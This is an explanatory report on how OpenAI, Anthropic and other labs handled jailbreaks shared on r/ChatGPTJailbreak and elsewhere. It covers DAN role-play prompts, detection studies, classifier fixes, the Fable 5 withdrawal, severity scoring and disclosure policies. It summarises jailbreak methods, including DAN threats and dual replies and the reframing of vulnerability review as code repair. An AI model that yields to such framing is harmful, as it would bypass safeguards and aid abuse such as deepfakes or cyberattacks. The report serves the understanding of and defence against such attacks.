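# How OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs responded to jailbreaks shared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and similar forums

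## What were the labs responding to?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce something its safeguards should block. Companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for sexual images of a real person. People began looking for ways around those refusals as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many published what they found. One of the best-known places they did so was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum (or "subreddit") on the discussion site Reddit. It had more than 229,000 users when Reddit closed it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb.

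Public sharing is awkward for the labs because the same post that alerts them to a flaw in a model also shows everyone else how to exploit it.

### Why jailbreaks work

A language model learns to refuse requests through training and does not check them against a list of banned topics. It first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and its developer then trains it on examples of good and bad answers. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model refuses most reliably when a request resembles the training examples, and unfamiliar wording can make a request unlike them even when its meaning is the same.

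*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of how chatbots might help people spy on others, cites earlier research that traced jailbreaks to two causes. One is the gap just described, where a model has abilities that its safety training barely covered. The other is that developers train a model both to carry out tasks and to refuse some of them, and a well-built prompt exploits the conflict between these aims. The paper also cites experiments in which ordinary persuasion, such as an emotional appeal or a claim of authority, made jailbreaks substantially more successful. Stronger models were sometimes easier to persuade than weaker ones.

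A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, so its user doesn't need a new trick for every question. Some of the early public prompts were very broad. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts from public forums and websites on six models, using 107,250 test samples across 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Five of the prompts got forbidden answers in 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

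Much of what such prompts unlocked was fairly mild. Across the six models, they most often got past restrictions on political lobbying, followed by legal opinions and then pornography. A high success rate in 2023 therefore meant that a company had failed to enforce its rules, not necessarily that the public had gained something dangerous.

A jailbreak that unblocks only certain kinds of content can still work on more than one company's model. In June 2026, researchers at the British security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images by slightly changing a popular joke prompt, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). A month later, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

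Because training leaves gaps, developers also add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A prompt can draw the main model into playing a character, but a separate classifier doesn't take on the role because it only sorts text into harmful and harmless. Checking answers has a further advantage, because a dangerous answer often looks much the same however the user phrased the question. Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake.

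The early versions of this second layer added little protection. Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards on the jailbreak prompts they had collected. OpenAI's moderation tool did best, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

### From DAN to a forum of its own

The first jailbreak to become famous used role-play. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* recounts how, in December 2022, the Reddit user u/walkerspider found that ChatGPT would pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character with no rules to follow. Other people took up the idea on r/ChatGPT, the largest forum about the chatbot. By February 2023 they were replacing old versions of the character with new ones, as Getahun (2023) described in *Breaking ChatGPT*.

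The prompts also grew more elaborate. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) analyses posts on r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI as of March 2023, when jailbreak discussion on both forums centred on DAN. By then the prompt included a threat to penalise the character for failing to answer. It also allowed two replies side by side, a "safe" one and an "unlocked" one, so that the model could both follow and violate its training in the same message.

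u/SessionGloomy, who wrote a version of DAN, told the online magazine Inverse that the field had been quiet for a while and that he wanted to "join the leagues" of DAN creators. His prompt, DAN Heavy, prohibited the stock phrases ChatGPT used to decline requests and instructed it to make up information instead. A model that stops refusing requests may still give false answers, and some of what DAN "revealed" was probably made up.

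Early in 2023 Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere and let visitors vote on how well each one worked. He told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer was "kind of like a video game". Shen and colleagues found 79 jailbreak prompts on the site, which stopped updating after May 2023.

r/ChatGPTJailbreak dates from the same months. The earliest prompts that Shen and colleagues collected there are from February 2023, and the forum attracted 12,800 members in half a year, enough to put it among the top 5% of subreddits. Up to the end of November 2023 they found 225 jailbreak prompts there, from 183 accounts, in a total of 1,602 posts. Reddit forums of this kind also carried news, house rules and users' feedback on whether a given prompt still worked.

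Across the 14 forums, websites and datasets in the study, 803 accounts shared jailbreak prompts, almost four in five of them only once. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. In September 2023, prompt-sharing websites overtook Reddit and Discord, a group-chat service, as the main source of new jailbreaks. r/ChatGPTJailbreak still kept growing, and by the time it closed it was roughly 17 times its 2023 size.

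### Why people did it

None of these studies polled the forum's members, so the evidence on motives comes from related groups. The broadest evidence is a survey from the summer of 2024, reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. A quarter of these regular users had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. However, the survey counted anyone who had tried to get an answer after a chatbot refused, which would include people who simply reworded a question. The figure is therefore a better guide to how common the impulse is than to how many people copy prompts from a forum. Grosse and Ebert doubt that jailbreaking should be treated purely as a security problem.

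People who go further seem to have similar reasons. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, reports on a study in the journal PLOS One of people who deliberately try to make language models fail. It catalogued 35 techniques and found curiosity and creativity at work, where one might have expected profit or malice. (Red-teaming, strictly speaking, means attacking a system with its owner's agreement. Hobbyists use the word more loosely.)

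Adult fiction is another large motive, and the evidence for it includes behaviour as well as self-reports. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines how people write stories with chatbots. The models refused about 23% of explicit prompts, compared with 1.9% of the rest. After a refusal, 17% of users' next prompts on sensitive subjects repeated the same text. When a chain of linked prompts contained a deliberate jailbreak, however, the first jailbreak came at the very start of the chain in 83.1% of cases. These writers expected to be refused and prepared for it, which a public library of prompts makes easier.

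Some users had worse purposes. A case involving pictures of real women brought the forum to the attention of the national press and then the US Senate.

### The ban of December 2025

In late December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into "bikini deepfakes", realistic fakes made without the women's consent. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) names r/ChatGPTJailbreak among the forums where users traded tips for this. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a thread about how easily Gemini produced sexual images, in which one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another user supplied it. It also reports that WIRED's reporters ran limited tests and found that basic prompts in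 plain English were enough, so people hardly needed the forum's expertise for this kind of abuse, though it gave them encouragement and an audience.

All three companies replied to WIRED. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the fake image after the magazine pointed them out. A Reddit spokesperson said that site rules prohibit intimate media made without consent and that Reddit had banned the subreddit. Google said that it has clear policies against using its tools for sexually explicit content and that it keeps updating the tools to reflect them. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier in the year it had loosened some restrictions on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations. It said that its rules still prohibit altering another person's likeness without consent, and that it acts against users who make explicit deepfakes, including by banning their accounts. In Mwende's account, neither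 Google nor OpenAI commented about the forum or said whether it had blocked the prompts in the thread.

The dates suggest that WIRED's article did not cause the forum's ban. PiunikaWeb reported the ban on 18 December, and the reports of WIRED's story date from 23 and 24 December. WIRED could still have contributed to the ban, because it alerted Reddit to the posts before the story appeared, but none of the accounts gives the date of that alert.

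Reddit's stated reason for closing the forum is also puzzling. Visitors saw a notice that the community had violated Rule 8, which in the 2024 version of Reddit's *Content Policy* reads "Don't break the site or do anything that interferes with normal use of Reddit." Rule 3, which forbids posting intimate images of people without their consent, seems to fit the deepfakes much better, and it is close to what the spokesperson cited when explaining the removal of the posts. The policy has no rule specifically against jailbreaking chatbots. Reddit did not explain, in the notice or in the spokesperson's published remarks, how the forum interfered with normal use of the site.

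The reporting contains no evidence that an AI company asked for the ban. PiunikaWeb says some users guessed that the prompts might have threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies like OpenAI. It also notes that the social network X was about to forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service, from 15 January 2026, and suggests that the platforms were acting together. It cites no document or witness for either idea. The commercial ties between Reddit and the labs show only a possible motive.

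After the closure, displaced members soon gathered on Discord servers, PiunikaWeb reported. On 13 January 2026, eight US senators cited the sari incident in a letter to the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. They asked for the companies' policies on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and a description of their technical guardrails by 29 January (U.S. Senate, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026). The letter was not addressed to OpenAI.

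Reddit decides whether to impose a ban of this sort, and a ban doesn't fix the flaws in the models. When a jailbreak becomes public, a lab can fix it by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier. It can also warn the user or close their account. Or it can pay for the report, in the hope that the next person to find a flaw will tell the company first.

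## How do labs fix a jailbreak that has spread, and does the fix hold?

Once a lab notices a jailbreak, it reproduces the prompt, judges how much harm the jailbreak could do, and trains the model or a classifier to resist it. The lab can then keep the prompt as a test for later models. Labs publish little about how they handled any particular forum prompt, so the best evidence comes from their safety reports, research papers and one unusually public case in June 2026.

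### From noticing a prompt to testing for it

Reading the forums is the simplest way to find new jailbreaks, but it misses some. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, so a lab that watched only Reddit could have missed it for months. Prompt-sharing websites were usually the last to get a new jailbreak, on average 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

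The labs can also look for jailbreaks in what their own users type. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) described a set of "production jailbreaks" found in ChatGPT traffic. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, the model in the June 2026 case, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives research on jailbreaks as a reason. Outside researchers also report some jailbreaks to the labs, for example through a programme for Fable 5 on the bug-reporting site HackerOne.

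A lab then needs to know whether the prompt works and how broadly. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this step by separating the jailbreak from the forbidden question, attaching it to other questions known to be harmful, and checking whether a model answers them. The system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It also caught some new kinds of attack that an ordinary detector missed.

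The next choice is whether to retrain the model or a classifier. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A lab can update a separate classifier much more often. Retraining the model makes more sense for a general weakness. For example, OpenAI trained o1 to put system messages ahead of messages from developers who build on the model, and developers' messages ahead of users'. In one test, a system message told the model to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, and users tried to trick it into revealing the answer. OpenAI found that o1 resisted 95% of the time, compared with 33% for the older GPT-4o. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where a system message banned a phrase and a developer's message pushed the model to write it.

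*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people at Anthropic, studied how well a classifier could adapt to a jailbreak after a single example. For each of six known attack strategies, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 imitations of an observed attack, aimed at a range of harmful requests. They used the imitations and some harmless requests to build five kinds of defence, which they tested on three models.

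The best defence was to retrain a classifier that checks users' requests. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for attacks that the researchers had altered, as a forum member might after a patch. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Automatically written text filters also worked well against the original strategies, but lost much more of their effectiveness when the attacks changed.

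A fast fix is therefore technically possible, at least under experimental conditions. But the experiment gave the defenders an example of a successful attack at the start, so it does not measure how long a lab would take to find one. The attacks also came from published research methods, not forums.

Labs can reuse old jailbreaks as tests after fixing them. OpenAI tested o1 on jailbreaks found in production and on three other collections: publicly known jailbreaks combined with forbidden requests from its standard safety tests, jailbreaks from human red-teamers, and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. The o1 models resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-4o did, especially on StrongReject. This is good evidence that OpenAI reuses public jailbreaks as tests, but the o1 system card doesn't say when OpenAI found or fixed each one.

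### What outsiders measured

The clearest sign of an actual fix comes from 2023, when Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI seems to have made the system recognise the prompts. The November version still answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as before, roughly 41% of the time, but it refused to answer even a simple sum when the researchers put it inside one of the old prompts.

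The fix was easy to get around. Changing 1% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten tries. Three prompts from less popular families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

The study gives only a rough measure of how quickly OpenAI responded. It places the improvement somewhere between the June and November versions of the model. Some of the prompts had been circulating since January, so they probably worked for at least five months. But the researchers tested snapshots of the model, so they wouldn't have seen any changes OpenAI made to the ChatGPT website between versions. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which had not acknowledged the findings by the time the paper was submitted.

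Even a good fix gets worse with age, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and didn't update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained a detector every week on its own judgements of the latest prompts, with no new human labels. This reduced the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false positive per thousand harmless requests. The method works because most public jailbreaks change gradually, and it fails when a completely new kind appears.

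Piet and colleagues used 3,900 public jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests because they had no access to the labs' own traffic. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. Their results suggest that a lab should update its classifiers often, but they don't show how often any lab does.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 198 prompts collected from online communities between January and May 2025, each altered in 71 ways. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful answers, but another 44.9% produced partial or ambiguous ones. The rate of clearly harmful answers ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which did worse than older Claude models.

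Gasmi and colleagues tested the prompts only once, so they couldn't tell whether a lab had fixed a failed prompt or it had never worked. Some of their changes may also have broken prompts that worked as posted, and the three subreddits they followed did not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Their results therefore don't establish that the labs had become quick at fixing forum jailbreaks.

Some jailbreaks can also work very well even when the average success rate is low. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. It also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks. Blocking individual prompts evidently leaves many combinations of techniques that still work.

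### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented fix was for a jailbreak that came from a large company, not a forum. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but much stronger safeguards.

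Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper at Anthropic's request, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they presented the task as an ordinary repair. They then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

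Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

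In its statement that day, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported this later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It then tried the same task on other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

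The administration thought the jailbreak was serious because of what the model could do without its safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that any bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon is serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials may also have been alarmed by a suspicion, reported by the news site Semafor, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

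It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described hours of unsuccessful talks early on June 12. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. It seems clear that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online while it argued that the flaw was minor. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also faulted Anthropic for dismissing the government's concerns.

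Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that the controls were unjustified. In her view, the researchers had only asked for normal defensive work, and any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her judgement carries weight because she had read the paper, but Anthropic chose her to read it. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about the value of such models to defenders than about this jailbreak.

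Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

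The 99% figure applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic did not publish a figure for altered versions of it, and the classifiers in Peng and colleagues' experiment lost some of their advantage against altered jailbreaks.

The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had already given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. The new classifier wrongly flags even more routine coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic hasn't said how many. In July, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders were now getting answers from a weaker model, as she had warned.

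### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the administration had no agreed standard for deciding whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
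| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

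The sum of the four scores determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, for instance, or would take a long time to fix.

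A jailbreak posted on an open forum would get the full score for discoverability, but it would still be rated CJS-0 if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, would have rated as severe. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result today would rate CJS-0. Amazon's technique would probably also rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without anyone fixing it, because other models become able to produce the same result.

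The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it has no rating for the deepfakes that brought r/ChatGPTJailbreak to public attention. Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has not set deadlines for the lower levels.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate ordinary security flaws. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping draft the scale, but there is no sign that any other lab has adopted it. In late November 2026, Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft.

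## Do labs punish people who share jailbreaks, or welcome them?

Labs do some of both. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid jailbreaking a model without permission, and both can close an account for it. Neither company's usage rules mention posting a jailbreak on a forum. Both companies also invite outsiders to report some kinds of jailbreak, but offer them little protection.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends Claude a prompt, including people who reach it through another company's product. It prohibits intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking as an example. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the contract with individual users, so unauthorized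 jailbreaking also breaches that contract.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users in most countries outside Europe, prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The ban on testing is broader because it also covers someone who tries an old jailbreak that no longer works and so circumvents nothing. Read literally, it would cover a repeat of the experiments that Shen and colleagues ran in 2023. The policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training rival models, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it distinguishes evaluation from safety testing.

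Both companies make exceptions for people they have approved. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its rules, case by case. Anthropic can authorise a jailbreak in advance, and people working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards through its verification programmes. Its policy also has a standing exemption for authorised security research, but this applies only to the rules on attacking computer systems. A company's security team may therefore use Claude to look for holes in the company's own network, but it needs Anthropic's permission to look for holes in Claude's guardrails.

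Users who jailbreak a model can break a second rule, depending on what they use the jailbreak for. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, so a user who jailbreaks Claude to write erotica breaks two rules. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything that sexualises minors, but its policies contain no general ban on explicit writing for adults, so a user who jailbreaks ChatGPT to write erotica might break only the rule against circumventing safeguards. Anthropic also forbids people to use Claude to get around the guardrails of other services, which seems to cover asking it to write a jailbreak for ChatGPT.

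Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. It says that running into a block is not in itself a violation, which protects users whose harmless requests are blocked by its classifiers, as many are. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around its content filters as a common reason for a warning, and states that further violations may lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI's terms don't require it to warn anyone first. They also let it enforce a rule that it hasn't enforced before, so jailbreakers it has ignored for a year can still lose their accounts. Users of either company can appeal a ban.

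### Posting a jailbreak and using one

These rules govern what people do with the product, and someone who copies a prompt from one forum to another without trying it has not used ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's terms forbid users from helping anyone else reverse engineer its models, but the clause on safety measures doesn't mention helping others.

This distinction protects few of the people who write jailbreaks. Almost anyone who posts a working prompt has tried it first, and trying it breaks the rules. Posting a screenshot of the model's answer nearly amounts to admitting this, although the company would still have to connect the forum username with a customer's account. The distinction matters more for moderators, people who collect other users' prompts, and journalists who describe them.

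### How often do labs ban people?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to ban a user. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, flag suspicious activity. Trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because the automated systems may miss what the user intended. If the staff find a bannable offence, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The document is mainly about violence, but it also lists attempts to circumvent safeguards as a prohibited use. It gives no figures for bans.

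OpenAI suspended the accounts of hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, The Decoder reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Some of these users may not have needed a jailbreak, so the case is better evidence that OpenAI acts on dangerous requests than that it pursues people for jailbreaking.

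Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from the January and July editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, but Anthropic does not publish a separate figure for jailbreaking, so the rise does not show that it was cracking down on jailbreakers. The totals cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They also count accounts rather than people, so one spammer with a thousand accounts could add a thousand bans.

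Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In both periods, there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes or that it had become more willing to reverse bans. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000, since some people who could have won an appeal won't have made one.

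### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

A lab can also dispute that a publicly shared jailbreak is really a jailbreak. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed on X to have broken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said the method used several AI agents together and had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also published screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

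Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public. The company did not confirm that the system prompt was genuine. VPN Central mentions no penalty against Pliny. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline that week followed a separate report from Amazon to Anthropic.

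Anthropic may well have been right about the screenshots, because a prompt that gets Fable 5 to answer a request it would otherwise refuse has not necessarily bypassed its separate classifiers. But the company used a much narrower definition of a jailbreak than its own usage policy does. Under that policy, instructing Claude to produce harmful outputs in order to get around its guardrails is enough. A user could therefore lose an account for jailbreaking Claude while Anthropic told the press that no jailbreak had taken place.

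This kind of answer also means that a jailbreaker who wants to prove the company wrong in public has to publish something more dangerous. A private report avoids that problem, provided that the company accepts such reports and doesn't punish the sender.

### The argument for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. Its advocates ask AI companies for both legal protection, so that researchers who follow a company's rules for disclosing flaws aren't sued, and technical protection, so that their accounts aren't suspended. A researcher can lose months of work to a suspension even if the company takes no legal action.

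Advocates argue that without these promises, people avoid useful research because they can't tell what will get them into trouble. Researchers with jobs and reputations to protect are the most likely to be put off. An anonymous forum user can open another account, though that also breaks the rules. Strict rules could therefore discourage careful researchers more than they discourage people who post jailbreaks for fun.

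Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that looking for harmful outputs violates the companies' usage policies. They added that existing safe harbours may not apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

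In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at many of the labs and has found them willing to listen, but he says they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men do this work themselves and would benefit from better treatment, but Barton-Cooper's complaint is specific and can be checked, and it concerns the sort of jailbreak a company should want to hear about.

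Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that labs sometimes prefer not to know about risks. Legal scholars have warned that if a developer documents a risk, people later harmed could use the record to show negligence. This gives labs a motive to leave reports unanswered, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that any lab has ignored a report for this reason.

### Why the labs are cautious

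A researcher and an attacker may send the same prompt, so the rule against jailbreaking would be very hard to enforce if anyone could escape a ban by claiming to be doing research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Both agree with the labs that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak publicly before the developer has fixed it.

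Google objects to disclosure programmes for a different reason. It argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a system built for reporting individual bugs is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues largely support this claim, so individual reports are useful even if Google is right that they won't solve the underlying problem.

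HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a model text that companies can adopt, is meant to protect only researchers who act in good faith. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith research from any terms of service that would restrict it. The company also agrees not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypassed technical protections, and to make their good faith known if someone else sues them. In return, researchers must design their tests to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make the system safer. They may lose the protection if they refuse to hand over findings without payment.

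The statement covers only research reported to the company, so it wouldn't help someone who posts a jailbreak on Reddit without telling the lab. This condition addresses much of the labs' concern about false claims, because an attacker has little reason to report a jailbreak that still works. The statement contains no express promise to leave accounts open, but a company that has waived its terms has lost its main reason for closing accounts.

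### What the labs now promise

Anthropic's general promise is weaker than HackerOne's model. In the May 2026 rules for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. It alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and it doesn't mention account bans. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to email those to a separate address, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them, but it is unclear whether even the promise about legal action covers people who do so.

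In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic writes that it "fully" supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. It also encourages people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company. These statements are about as close as the policy comes to praising outsiders who look for weaknesses, and they favor people who go to the company first.

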